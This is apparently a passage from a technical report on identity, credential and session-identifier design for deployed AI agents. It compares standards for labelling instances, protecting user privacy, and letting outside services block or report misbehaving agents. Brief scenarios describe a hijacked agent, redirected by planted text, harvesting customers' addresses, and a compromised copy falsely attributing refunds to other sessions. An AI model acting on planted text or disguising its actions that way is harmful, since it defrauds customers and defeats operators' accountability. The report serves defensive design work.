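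Agent credentials often have much shorter lifetimes. Suppose a thief copies a credential with lifetime *T* at a random moment. If the software replaces credentials only when they expire, the copy works for *T*/2 on average. If the software replaces them halfway through their lifetime, as SPIRE does by default, the thief always copies one in the first half of its life. The copy then works for between *T*/2 and *T*, or 3*T*/4 on average, which is 50% longer.

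| Credential lifetime | Longest exposure | Average, replaced at expiry | Average, replaced at half-life | Most requests at ten a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 6,000 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 45 minutes | 36,000 |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours | 18 hours | 864,000 |

A program can make thousands of requests in even ten minutes, so *Identity Management for Agentic AI* proposes limiting the number of operations as well as the time. If each of the retailer's credentials allowed 50 requests, a thief could make at most 50 with a stolen one, however long it lasted. But the services that accept the credential would need to share a count, or the thief could make 50 requests at each of them.

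The exposure can also last longer than the stolen credential. A thief with a ten-minute certificate and its private key could use them in the last minute to obtain a one-hour access token, and have access for up to 70 minutes. A service can prevent this by requiring a valid certificate along with the token. Google's 24-hour certificates are therefore less risky than they might look in the table. A thief who copies only an access token can't use it at Google's own services, whereas anyone who copies an unbound ten-minute token can use it until it expires. SPIFFE gives SPIRE's default lifetimes as one hour for certificates and five minutes for JWTs, which work without a key.

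Short credential lifetimes protect against a thief who has copied one credential and can't get another. An attacker who still controls the instance can keep renewing its credentials, so the issuer has to refuse the next renewal to cut off access. Kasselman and colleagues treat each renewal as a chance to check the agent's software and surroundings before issuing another credential. More frequent checks require the issuer to sign more credentials.

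A ten-minute credential suits the retailer's sessions because it expires at about the time the conversation ends. AWS's temporary credentials last at least 15 minutes, so they would remain valid for five minutes or more after the conversation ended. A fourteen-day session, which AgentCore now permits, would need 336 successive one-hour credentials, and the issuer could end it at any of the 335 renewals.

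## How can an instance identifier be nested under a stable deployment identity?

A nested identifier links an instance or session to a stable identifier for its deployment or class. With one, the retailer could keep two access rules, one for Europe and one for the US, and still log which of its 200 copies made a refund. An operator can make the link in at least five ways:

- write both parts in one string
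- put them in separate fields of one token
- give each copy its own key under a shared name
- let the deployment sign credentials for its own copies
- create temporary directory records from a template

The five differ most in who vouches for the instance part, which becomes important when an attacker controls one of the copies.

### One path with both parts

The simplest method adds the instance to the end of the deployment's name. Rosomakho and Salowey give the example of a payment service with a path that ends in `/instance/1234`. For copy 17 in Europe, the retailer's version could be:

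`wimse://retailer.example/support/eu/instance/17`

Here `retailer.example` is the trust domain. The issuer signs the whole string inside a credential, so it vouches equally for the deployment and the copy, and anyone reading a log can see both. The retailer replaces its copies every day, so in practice it would need to give each copy a longer value than "17" and never reuse it. Otherwise today's copy 17 and tomorrow's would look the same in the logs.

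Chan and colleagues suggest a shorter form, `system_identifier:instance_identifier`, which for the retailer might be `support-v3:8c41`. In this report's terms, that nests a session directly under a class. The class identifier would be a poor basis for access rules because it changes with the model, so the retailer could put the deployment first instead, as in `support-eu:8c41`.

Both forms are hard to match against access rules, because services that follow the WIMSE draft compare whole identifiers, so they won't apply the deployment's rule to copy 17. Rosomakho and Salowey advise against prefix matching unless a policy specifies it, because this may authorize the wrong software. For example, a rule that accepted everything starting with `support/eu` would also accept `support/eu-test/instance/3`. Ending the prefix with a slash would exclude the test system, but the rule would still cover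 anything later added under that path, such as `support/eu/admin`. A safer policy would require the exact trust domain, then `support/eu/instance/`, then exactly one more path segment.

The retailer can set such a policy for its own services, but not for other companies. A courier firm that compared whole strings would need 100 new entries a day for the European copies alone. The retailer also couldn't write `support/eu?instance=17` and ask services to ignore the ending, because a WIMSE identifier, unlike a web address, can't include extra details after a question mark or a hash sign.

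### One identity in each credential

*WIMSE Workload Credentials*, a draft from the WIMSE group (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026), requires each credential to carry exactly one workload identifier for authentication and authorization. This identifier is the `sub` (subject) field in a token, and the only workload identifier in the subject alternative name field of a certificate.

When software has several labels, such as a stable service name and an instance number, its credential must contain "the identity required for the access decision". The operator can't add the other label as a second workload identifier, but can put it in the token's serial number, an additional claim (a named field in the token) or a separate credential.

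Campbell and colleagues want to keep authorization and auditing unambiguous. If a certificate contained both `support/eu` and `support/eu/instance/17`, the order database might apply its access rule to one and log the other. An investigator would then find an action logged under an identifier that had no permission to perform it.

The right identifier for the retailer's credentials therefore depends on its access rules. If the rules name deployments, each credential should contain `support/eu`. It should contain the longer identifier only if services grant access to individual copies or have a policy for matching longer identifiers.

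With separate credentials, copy 17 would have one certificate for access and another to show which copy it is, doubling the number of certificates the issuer has to sign. A serial number needs less work, since the issuer can record which copy received each token and services can log the number. However, the number identifies a token rather than a copy, so a day-long instance with hourly tokens would appear in the logs under 24 serial numbers, and only the issuer's records would connect them. Serial numbers are also optional in WIMSE tokens, because some systems that generate tokens don't support them.

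### The deployment as subject, the instance as a claim

With an additional claim, the instance can keep one name from token to token. A token for copy 17 might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "wimse://retailer.example/support/eu",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "cnf": { "jwk": "(copy 17's public key)" },
  "retailer.example/instance": "17"
}
```

The order database compares `sub` with its rule for Europe and finds an exact match. It can then log the instance. The `exp` field gives the expiry time, and `cnf` ties the token to a key that only copy 17 should hold. The issuer signs the entire token and so vouches for the instance as well as the deployment.

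This arrangement meets Kasselman and colleagues' requirement that each agent have exactly one WIMSE identifier. They also allow credentials to carry additional attributes. But their minimum audit record has no field for these attributes, so the retailer would have to configure its services to log the instance.

The claim may have no effect outside the retailer's own systems. Recipients must ignore claims they don't understand, so the courier firm would accept the token but might never record the instance. Campbell and colleagues let operators add claims freely in a closed environment, preferably with names unlikely to clash, which is why the example includes the retailer's domain. Somebody must register the claim with IANA, which maintains the internet's lists of standard names, before it is used more widely.

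Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, already issues tokens of this kind. It runs containers in groups called pods, and a pod is close to an instance as defined here. Many pods can share a service account, the identity they use for access. In the example token in Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, the subject is the service account, and a separate claim contains the pod's name and unique ID. For the retailer, the subject could be `system:serviceaccount:support:agent-eu` and the pod could be `agent-eu-17`. One goal of *KEP-4193*, a Kubernetes proposal to improve these tokens, was to let an investigator follow one token's actions through the audit log and trace the token to its origin.

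The Kubernetes tokens also show that a signed claim can go out of date. When a pod presents its token to the API server that controls the cluster, the server checks that the pod still exists and has the same unique ID, so a new pod with the old name can't use the old token. An outside service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept a deleted pod's token until it expires, by default after an hour. To avoid this, the service can send the token to the API server for review.

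The token also names the machine the pod runs on so that other software needn't look it up, but the API server doesn't verify that claim when a pod uses the token. A payment service that used these tokens to investigate a refund would need to know which claims had been checked, and when.

The example token in the Kubernetes documentation isn't tied to a key. If someone stole such a token from copy 17 and used it at a service that validates tokens offline, the log would attribute the thief's requests to copy 17. A WIMSE token avoids this because the sender has to prove that it holds the matching key.

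An instance claim adds no signatures if each copy already has its own token, but a session claim requires a new token for every conversation.

### One client with many keys

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for giving software limited access to a service. The software, called a client, requests an access token from an authorization server and presents it to the service. A `client_id` identifies the client. If all 100 European copies use the `client_id` "support-eu", a service that receives only this identifier can't tell them apart.

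A draft by Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026), *OAuth 2.0 Attestation-Based Client Authentication*, keeps the shared `client_id` but gives each copy its own key. The process has four steps:

1. Copy 17 generates a pair of keys. It sends the public key to a client attester, normally a back-end service that the operator runs, and can include evidence about its software and hardware.
2. The attester checks the evidence and confirms that copy 17 controls the private key.
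3. The attester signs a statement that contains the shared `client_id` and copy 17's public key.
4. Copy 17 sends the statement to the authorization server, along with a fresh proof that it made with its private key.

The contents of the statement can be very short:

```
{
  "sub": "support-eu",
  "iat": 1796468400,
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "cnf": { "jwk": "(copy 17's public key)" }
}
```

A rule for "support-eu" matches every European copy. But the required fields don't include a name for copy 17, so only its key distinguishes it from the others. The draft has no way to replace the key in an existing statement, so a copy with a new key needs a new statement. If the retailer identified copies by their keys, a copy that changed its key at noon would look like two copies in the logs.

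McGuinness points out another gap. The draft by Looker and colleagues authenticates a copy to the authorization server, but does not define how the copy should appear in the access token that the server then issues. A related proposal, the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion*, fills this gap for software in general, and McGuinness adapts it for agents. The attester gives each agent instance an identifier that is unique among all the instances it vouches for. If the retailer used one for each session, a token for a signed-in customer's conversation might contain:

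```
{
  "client_id": "support-eu",
  "sub": "customer-20519",
  "act": { "sub": "sess-8c41" },
  "cnf": "(a key that copy 17 holds)"
}
```

The order database can use `client_id` to decide what the deployment may do and `sub` to decide whose orders it may read, then record the session from `act`, which identifies the actor. When the agent acts on its own authority, there is no customer to name, so the session's identifier goes in `sub` instead. A service that bases a rule on `sub` would then treat each conversation as a new principal. A rule meant to cover the whole deployment should use `client_id`.

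McGuinness also covers agents that start other agents. Each sub-agent presents its own evidence to the authorization server, so the token can list a chain of actors that an attester has checked. If session 8c41 started a sub-agent to handle a refund, the payment service could see both, but it would see only the session if the sub-agent borrowed the session's credential.

An older OAuth standard, *OAuth 2.0 Dynamic Registration* (Richer, 2015), arranges the names in the opposite way. It recommends that `client_id` vary between instances and that a second value, `software_id`, stay the same for all of them. Copy 17 could have the `client_id` "c-70931" and the `software_id` "support-agent". The `software_id` should also stay the same across updates, so it covers more than an agent class.

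However, a passage from the same standard in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* lets an authorization server give one `client_id` to several instances of a client. A `client_id` in the payment service's log could therefore refer to one copy or a hundred, and the service would have to ask the retailer which.

### Copies certified by their deployment

A deployment can also sign credentials for its own copies, which reduces the central issuer's work. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) Proxy Certificate Profile* (Tuecke, Welch and colleagues, 2004) standardised a method from grid computing, in which organisations pool their computers for large jobs. In one of its examples, an engineer named Steve wants a service to move large files overnight while his laptop is offline. The service needs some of Steve's authority but shouldn't have his private key.

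The solution is a proxy certificate, which the holder of an ordinary certificate can sign without contacting a central authority. The new certificate has its own key, and its name consists of the signer's name plus one more part. The retailer could use these names:

- `O=Retailer, CN=support-eu` for the deployment
- `O=Retailer, CN=support-eu, CN=17` for copy 17
- `O=Retailer, CN=support-eu, CN=17, CN=8c41` for a session on copy 17

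A relying party follows the signatures from the session to copy 17, then to the deployment and the authority that certified it. The signatures prove that the session belongs to Europe, so the relying party can apply the deployment's access rules without guessing from the spelling of the name.

The signer can pass on all of its rights, none of them, or only those a policy in the certificate allows. The policy can't grant a right the signer lacks. Suppose the European deployment may read orders and make refunds, and a session's certificate allows it to read orders and change addresses. The session would inherit only the right to read orders. The signer can also limit how many levels of certificate may follow, so the retailer could prevent a hijacked session from certifying anything else.

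The retailer would benefit most if the central issuer certified each instance and each instance certified its own sessions. With hourly certificates, the issuer would still sign 4,800 a day. Each instance would sign 720 session certificates a day, or one every two minutes. The two-second sub-agent mentioned earlier would also not have to wait for the central issuer.

The retailer could reduce the central work further by certifying only the two deployments, which would take 48 hourly certificates a day. But something in each deployment would then have to hold the signing key. If all 100 European copies held it, an attacker who took over one could create a certificate in the name of any other. A separate signing service in Europe would avoid this, but the retailer would in effect be running a second issuer.

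The 2004 standard has practical drawbacks. Relying parties need extra software to check the chain, and they may reject proxy certificates altogether. If they don't understand a certificate's policy, they must refuse the request or ignore the whole chain. Tuecke and colleagues don't define a way to revoke a proxy certificate, so the signer has to rely on short lifetimes. A proxy certificate also can't serve as a WIMSE certificate, because the standard forbids the field that WIMSE uses for the workload identifier.

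An operator could build something similar with WIMSE tokens, but it would need to plan its trust domains carefully. Campbell and colleagues tell relying parties to keep a list of authorized issuers for each trust domain. If the retailer authorized its European deployment to sign for all of `retailer.example`, an attacker there could also create identifiers for the US. Giving each deployment its own domain would prevent this:

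`wimse://support-eu.retailer.example/instance/17`

A rule for Europe would then have to accept every instance in that domain, so services would again need a policy that does more than compare whole identifiers.

### Temporary directory identities

Entra keeps the link in its directory. As described earlier, an orchestrator can create a temporary agent identity from a blueprint and delete it when the session ends. For one of the retailer's sessions, the record might contain:

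| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | `3f9a61d2-…` |
| Display name | support-eu session 8c41 |
| Blueprint | support-eu |

The identity's ID doesn't contain the deployment's name, so anyone who finds the ID in a log has to look up the connection.

The inherited permissions that Microsoft describes wouldn't help if the retailer's order database kept its own list of permitted IDs, because the list would need a new entry for every session. The database could avoid this by checking the permissions in the token instead.

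The software that holds the blueprint's credential can get Entra to sign a token for any agent identity under the blueprint, so a valid token for session 8c41 doesn't prove that session 8c41 made the request. The creation delays and directory limits described earlier also apply.

### How the five compare

The table assumes hourly credentials that the retailer replaces when they expire.

| Method | Who vouches for the instance | What a relying party can verify | Central work for 200 instances | How a rule for Europe matches |
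|---|---|---|---|---|
| One path | The issuer | Deployment and instance together | 4,800 signatures a day | Through a prefix policy |
| Additional claim | The issuer | Deployment, and the instance if it understands the claim | 4,800 signatures a day | Exactly, on `sub` |
| Shared client, separate keys | The client attester | That the attester approved the key for this client; a name for the copy needs an extra claim | 4,800 statements a day, plus access tokens | Exactly, on `client_id` |
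| Local signing | The deployment or a local signer; an instance vouches for its sessions | The chain of signatures | 4,800 signatures a day, or 48 if only the deployments need central certificates | On the deployment's name, if the service accepts the chain |
| Temporary directory identity | The software that holds the blueprint's credential | That Entra issued a token for the identity | 200 new directory records a day | Through inherited permissions |

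The additional claim looks like the best way to name instances in most cases, because existing rules for the deployment keep working, the issuer vouches for the instance, and services that don't need the extra detail can ignore it. Local signing becomes more attractive when the retailer wants a separate credential for each session, because the central issuer's work doesn't grow with the number of sessions.

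### When a compromised copy mislabels a session

The methods also differ in how well they resist false labels. A valid signature prevents two of the attacks that Chan and colleagues warn about, tampering in transit and forgery in the issuer's name, as long as the attacker doesn't have the issuer's key. Instance spoofing, their term for using a genuine identifier for a different agent, is harder to prevent. Tying the credential to a key stops a thief who has only copied the credential, but not an attacker who controls a legitimate instance of the agent and can use its key.

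Suppose an attacker takes over copy 17, makes a refund during Anna's conversation and labels the request with Ben's session identifier. If copy 17 signs the whole request, the payment service will find the signature valid. The signature proves that copy 17 sent the request with Ben's label, but not that the refund came from Ben's session. If nothing outside the software checks the session labels it writes, the attacker could attribute the refund to any of the 500 open sessions in Europe whose identifiers the attacker knew.

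A signed instance name makes the false label easier to detect. The payment service's log would show that the request came from copy 17. If the retailer separately recorded where each session ran, and Ben's session was on copy 42, the two records would conflict, and the retailer would know to investigate the five sessions on copy 17. If Ben's session was also on copy 17, the records would match and the false label would be much harder to spot.

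The retailer could restrict the attacker further by having another system sign the session labels, such as the server that accepts customers' chats. That server would sign a label for each conversation and pass both to an instance. Copy 17 would receive labels only for its own sessions and couldn't create one for a session on copy 42. The labels should expire when their sessions do. If they lasted all day, an attacker could save them and, by the evening, blame its actions on any of about 720 conversations. If they lasted ten minutes, it could use only the labels from the five open sessions.

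Signed labels can't separate those five sessions, because the attacker has all of their labels. To separate them, the retailer would have to isolate each session, for example in its own virtual machine, and prevent the other sessions from accessing its key.

If instances sign the certificates for their own sessions, a compromised instance can sign any number of them, including certificates for sessions that never took place. Each certificate would still contain the instance's name, so if copy 17 were compromised, the retailer would know which copy to shut down. But the retailer couldn't rely on the session name to settle a customer's complaint.

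A client attester gives similar protection only if it is separate from the copy. Looker and colleagues warn that a server should rely on an attester's claims only as far as it trusts that attester. They also allow for clients with no back end, where each copy acts as its own attester and, if compromised, could sign false claims about itself. In McGuinness's proposal, the attester is usually the platform's control plane, the software that starts, supervises and stops instances. An attacker in copy 17 would then have to deceive or take over the control plane as well to choose a new identifier for that copy.

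### When a session moves to another instance

If every session ends on the instance where it began, the retailer can nest the session under the instance:

`support/eu/instance/17/session/8c41`

This works badly when sessions move. If copy 17 crashes and the conversation resumes on copy 42, the identifier changes to `support/eu/instance/42/session/8c41`. A service that compares whole identifiers would treat this as a different session. If the retailer had blocked the old identifier because of planted text, the hijacked conversation could continue under the new one. A limit of one refund per session would also reset. If 2% of the retailer's sessions moved once, 2,880 conversations a day would have two identifiers.

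When sessions can move, the retailer should therefore nest the session directly under the deployment and record the instance beside it:

| Part of the token | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | `support/eu` | `support/eu` |
| Session | `8c41` | `8c41` |
| Instance | `17` | `42` |
| Key | Copy 17's key | Copy 42's key |

A block on session 8c41 would then work on both copies, and the logs would still show which copy handled each request. This is possible because McGuinness's rules forbid deriving an identifier from a key. Copy 42 can generate its own key, and the attester can issue new evidence that combines that key with the old session identifier, so copy 17 never has to share its private key.

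Before issuing the new evidence, the attester should make sure that copy 17 has stopped working on the session. Otherwise, both copies could act as session `8c41` at once. If both have already continued the conversation, the retailer could give each branch its own identifier with a link to the original, as Chan and colleagues do for regenerated replies. For example, it could name the branches `b03e` and `d719` and record `8c41` as the parent of each. An investigator could then find the shared part of the conversation and distinguish what happened on each copy afterwards.

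A move can also interrupt the agent's access to other services. OAuth clients often hold a refresh token, which lets them obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. The draft by Looker and colleagues ties this token by default to the key of the copy that received it. If a customer had let the agent use an account at another company, copy 42 couldn't use copy 17's refresh token, and the customer might have to approve the access again. A profile (a version of the standard for a particular use) can tie the refresh token to something else if it defines how the client proves the connection. An operator whose sessions often move would need such a profile, or a separate service that stays in place and holds the refresh tokens.

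## What should outside services see, and can they act on it?

The retailer can look up any session in its own records, but the courier firm, the payment service and other companies' websites know only what arrives with each request. They can use that information to recognise an agent they have dealt with before, limit or block the agent, and complain to its operator. They can also use it to build a record of the person the agent is working for.

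### What a website receives

Websites have mostly recognised automated visitors by their network address or by a name in the request, which any program can copy. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a stronger method to the IETF's Web Bot Auth group. The operator publishes its agent's public keys at a web address, which becomes the agent's identifier. The agent signs each request and includes this address, so the website can fetch the keys and check the signature. The website must not base any rule on the address until it has linked the key to that address.

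A valid signature proves that the sender holds a key from that address, but not who runs the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anybody authorized the request.

The retailer's European agent could use `https://support-eu.retailer.example`. Meunier and Major say a key should represent a role, a company or an automated service, and must not be tied to a particular person. If an operator wants websites to tell two agents apart, each should have its own keys and its own address. In practice, the address identifies something like a class or a deployment. The courier firm could log, limit or block the European agent by its address, but couldn't use the address to tell the agent's hundred copies apart.

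The signing keys might reveal which copy of the agent sent a request. Every request identifies the key used to sign it, and the draft recommends a unique key pair for each automated client. If the retailer treated each running copy as a client, its European address would list 100 keys, and any website could tell the copies apart. Giving each session its own key would add 72,000 entries a day, and the draft advises websites to reject lists with too many keys. The retailer could avoid both problems by having one gateway sign requests for every copy.

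### What a shop receives with a payment

Payment companies mainly want proof that a customer approved the purchase. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), this proof is a signed document called a mandate. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, now at version 0.2, gives the example of a user who wants a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. Suppose Ben gives a shopping agent that task and the retailer sells the shoes:

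1. The agent drafts an "open" mandate that lists the acceptable shops and items and contains the agent's public key. Ben approves it on a screen that the agent's language model doesn't control.
2. When the price drops, the retailer sends the agent a signed checkout.
3. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that checkout with its private key.
4. The retailer checks both mandates and returns a signed receipt.

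A separate payment mandate, which can contain Ben's budget, goes to the payment companies.

The retailer therefore learns that a particular key may buy these shoes, but not necessarily which agent holds the key. AP2 leaves identifying agents to the shopping protocol it works within, because a mandate's limits should hold even if the agent is untrustworthy. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every agent as a potential attacker.

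The agent's key can work at different levels, depending on how the software uses it. A new key for each task works much like a session identifier, while a single key for everything Ben buys identifies Ben's agent for as long as the key stays in use. Several copies of the agent could also hold the same key, but they would need to share their records. AP2 forbids an agent to approve a second checkout under an open mandate unless it has a receipt rejecting the first, and a copy that didn't know about the first checkout could break this rule and buy the shoes twice.

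In Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft that works with AP2, the customer's delegation to the agent typically lasts between 24 hours and 30 days, and the agent's final signed message lasts about five minutes. The credential for the customer's device typically lasts about a year. A shop that checked the whole chain of signatures would presumably see the device's key, so two shops could link Ben's purchases even if the agent used a new key for each one. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, is using Verifiable Intent and AP2 as a starting point for its own specifications.

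Visa identifies the agent more directly. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, Visa vets agents and gives each approved agent its own signing key. The agent also sends the shop what Visa calls "Consumer Recognition" data. A shop can therefore receive a coarse identifier for the agent along with quite specific information about the customer.

### How an identifier can track a person

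Suppose Anna contacts the retailer once a month about something she has bought, and each time the support agent looks up instructions on a website of product manuals. One month she asks about a blood-pressure monitor, and a few months later about a cot. What the website can learn about her depends on which identifier the agent sends:

| Identifier the website sees | How long it lasts | European conversations under it | What it links |
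|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Indefinitely | 72,000 a day | Anna's visits with everyone else's |
| Instance | One day | 720 | Anna's visit with 719 others that day |
| New identifier for each session | Ten minutes | 1 | Requests within one conversation |
| Permanent identifier for Anna's agent | Years | All of Anna's | Every visit Anna's agent makes |

A deployment identifier hides Anna among the deployment's other users. A new session identifier distinguishes her from them for ten minutes but doesn't let the website connect the monitor with the cot. Only the permanent identifier makes that connection possible, though it is no finer than the session identifier. How much an identifier reveals depends on how long it lasts as well as how many people share it.

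Chan and colleagues compare this kind of tracking to cookies, which websites use to recognise a returning browser. Services could record which identifiers they have seen even if the identifiers contain no personal information. A long-running agent could reveal a lot about its user's preferences, and advertisers or political campaigns could use that information to try to influence the agent's recommendations. A session identifier can also allow tracking if the session lasts long enough, as a fourteen-day session on AgentCore might.

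Changing the identifier doesn't stop a website from linking Anna's visits if something else in the agent's requests stays the same, such as her email address. Chan and colleagues add that times and details from incident reports could help identify a user. The retailer also needs some table linking session identifiers to customer accounts so it can investigate complaints, and an attacker could steal that table or a government could demand it. Short-lived identifiers therefore protect Anna from the website, but not from anyone who can get into the retailer's records.

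The retailer may also want to protect information about itself. Rosomakho and Salowey warn that a descriptive path can reveal how an organisation has set up its systems. A courier that received `support/eu/instance/17` would learn that the retailer runs European support separately and numbers its copies of the agent. If the retailer also numbered its sessions in order, the courier could compare numbers it received a day apart and find that Europe handles 72,000 conversations a day.

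Replacing the path with a random string would hide all this, but the courier could still track the string if it never changed. Rosomakho and Salowey also define a shorter form that contains only the scheme and trust domain, such as `wimse://retailer.example`. The retailer could use this form to tell a new supplier which identifiers to expect without revealing any particular one.

### A different identifier for each recipient

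OpenID Connect, a widely used standard for signing in to one website with an account from another, has a way to recognise returning users without giving every website the same identifier. The sign-in service can create a "pairwise" subject identifier, for example by calculating a hash:

SHA-256(website's sector + user's account number + secret value)

The sector is normally the website's host name, though several sites under the same control can share one. A user always gets the same identifier at one website and a different one elsewhere. Without the secret value, two websites can't tell that their identifiers refer to the same person.

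The retailer could do the same for its customers' agents, identifying Anna's agent as `p-71c2` to the manuals website and as `p-e09a` to the courier. Each service could still store her preferences or block her agent, but the two couldn't match their records by comparing identifiers. The keys would also have to differ. In Agent Auth, a protocol for identifying agents to online services, a host normally uses the same key pair with every server, so a bank and a shop that compared keys could see that the same host had contacted both. Hosts can prevent this by creating a separate key for each server.

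The disadvantage is that services can no longer warn each other about an agent. If Anna's agent attacked the courier, the courier could tell the manuals website to watch out for `p-e09a`, but the website would never see that identifier. A good reputation wouldn't carry over either. An investigator with logs from both companies would have to ask the retailer to connect the two identifiers. The retailer could still do that, and if several services complained about the same agent, it could see that the complaints were related.

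Pairwise identifiers also don't stop a single website from recording everything Anna's agent does there. The manuals website doesn't need to recognise her, so a new identifier for each session would protect her better.

### When a blocked agent can come back

A block has little effect if the agent can return under another name. Meunier and Major acknowledge that nothing stops an agent from abandoning its address and setting up another, because their protocol is for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. The identifier does leave out anything after a question mark in the address, so an agent can't vary that part to create endless identifiers from a single set of keys.

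Subdomains are free, however, so the retailer could replace `support-eu` with `support-eu2` in a few minutes. A website could respond by blocking everything under `retailer.example`. A blocked agent could also stop signing its requests. Under the draft, a website can't infer anything about the sender from a missing signature, so it has to decide for itself how to treat unsigned requests.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analysed this problem with game theory. In its model, many players meet at random and can cooperate with or cheat each other. Players come and go, sometimes make mistakes, and can take a new name whenever they like.

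Suppose a player gains *g* by cheating once and loses *d* by being treated as a newcomer. A player with a bad reputation can always start again as a newcomer, so no punishment can take away more than *d*. The other players can therefore deter cheating only by treating newcomers badly enough that *d* is at least *g*, and honest newcomers suffer the same loss.

Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues". They proved that, under their assumptions, no other stable arrangement can produce significantly more cooperation. Any rule that treats newcomers better also benefits cheats who return under new names.

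This makes session identifiers a poor basis for reputation. Suppose the courier limited each unfamiliar identifier to one request a minute for its first day. The retailer's European deployment would go through this only once. Its sessions last ten minutes, so the limit would apply to every session from start to finish. The limit on an instance would end just as the retailer replaced that instance.

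Friedman and Resnick also consider two alternatives. The first is an entry fee, which would let services trust newcomers immediately but would keep out anyone who expected to gain less than the fee. The second is a free pseudonym that its holder can't replace, and they show how to issue one using standard encryption. For agents, somebody would still have to decide who gets one. If every copy could have its own, a company could get thousands by starting more copies.

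John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) covers this second problem, one party using many identities at once. A network with no central authority to vouch for its members can test whether two identities belong to different computers by giving both a demanding task at the same moment. But an attacker with 100 times the minimum computing power can still pass as 100 members, and if the tests happen at different times, it can pass as any number. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker's identities can vouch for each other. Douceur concluded that such attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the members' resources are and how well the members coordinate.

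Agents make the attack easier because copying them is part of normal operation. If a review website counted one vote per instance identifier, the retailer could vote 200 times a day without breaking into anything. If it counted one per session identifier, the retailer could vote 144,000 times a day. The retailer's signature would show that each identifier was genuine, but not that it represented an independent opinion. If the identifiers were nested under a deployment, the website could at least see which ones belonged together and count them as one vote.

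### Limiting or blocking one misbehaving session

Request limits have the same weakness. Suppose each European session looks up one parcel, so the courier receives about 50 requests a minute. The courier sets a limit of 60 a minute for each identifier. If the deployment has a single identifier, the limit fits normal traffic. If each instance has its own, the 100 copies can together send 6,000 requests a minute, and the retailer can double that by starting another 100. If each session has its own, the 500 open sessions can together send 30,000.

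Under the deployment limit, however, one session stuck in a loop could send a request every second and leave no allowance for the other 499. The courier could prevent this with two limits, for example five requests a minute for each session and 60 for the deployment. The faulty session could then use only five, and the remaining 55 would be enough for the other sessions.

Now suppose that a customer hijacks a European session and makes the agent guess parcel numbers to find other people's addresses. The courier wants to block it straight away. The table shows how many innocent conversations would lose parcel tracking in the first hour, counting those already open and those that start later:

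| What the courier blocks | Innocent conversations affected in an hour | How the attacker could continue |
|---|---|---|
| The session | 0 | Open a new chat |
| The instance | 4 + 30 = 34 | Open a new chat, which has a 99% chance of reaching a different copy |
| The European deployment | 499 + 3,000 = 3,499 | Use the US chat |
| Both deployments | 999 + 6,000 = 6,999 | Find another company's agent |
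| The customer's permanent identifier | 0 | Create another customer account |

Blocking the instance is the worst choice here because it affects 34 innocent conversations and barely slows the attacker. Blocking the session harms nobody else but may work only until the attacker opens another chat. Blocking the deployment is more effective, but it also blocks thousands of customers who did nothing wrong. Blocking the permanent identifier could work well if accounts are hard to create, but the retailer would have to give the courier a way to track every customer.

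The courier could act against the session first and block the deployment only if new sessions kept doing the same thing. It would need to see both identifiers. Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign extra fields in a request, so the retailer could add a session label beside the European address. The courier would have to trust the retailer's systems to label sessions correctly. If the retailer used a new label for each conversation, the courier could report or block a session without being able to follow a customer from one visit to the next.

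### Reporting the agent to its deployer

Unlike the courier, the retailer can stop the session, look for the planted text and check whether the same customer has opened other chats. Chan and colleagues argue that agent identifiers would be useful for this kind of report. They imagine an agent that recommends media and shopping across many services until it malfunctions, spamming forums and overloading websites. Each service blocks the agent and uses its identifier to notify the deployer, the organisation that runs the agent for the user. When several reports arrive about one identifier, the deployer investigates and may shut the agent down.

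A service can already cancel the access token it gave an agent, or block the agent's network address. Chan and colleagues point out that neither would stop the agent from moving on to other services. The service could notify the user instead, but a user with many agents in the background might not notice. The deployer can stop the agent everywhere if the service reports it with an identifier specific enough for the deployer to find the right agent. If the courier reported only "support-eu" and the exact time, the retailer would begin with 500 candidates.

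Under AP2, a shop that rejects a mandate must send the agent a signed receipt with an error code. This helps an honest agent correct its mistake, but a hijacked agent might ignore it. AP2's documentation doesn't require the shop to also tell the agent's provider.

Chan and colleagues see several weaknesses in their own proposal, including that the deployer might ignore the reports. The courier could then only block sessions itself, and threatening to block all 500 might be its best way to get the retailer to act. That threat gives large deployers a reason to respond, but a deployer with few customers, or one that profits from the abuse, has much less to lose.

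Somebody could also lend an identifier to another person's agent, or use a trusted agent to buy something and pass it on. Chan and colleagues compare this to an adult buying alcohol for a minor. The lender risks lasting damage to the identifier's reputation, which may discourage lending. This deterrent is weaker for identifiers that expire in ten minutes, since they have little reputation to damage.

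Some agents have no deployer because people run them on their own computers. A report about such an agent could go only to the user, who might be the one misusing it. If services required identifiers, honest users of these agents might have to switch to a commercial provider or lose access. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service that would issue identifiers to these agents, much as Let's Encrypt issues website certificates. They also suggest letting agents without identifiers keep using services, perhaps with lower request limits.
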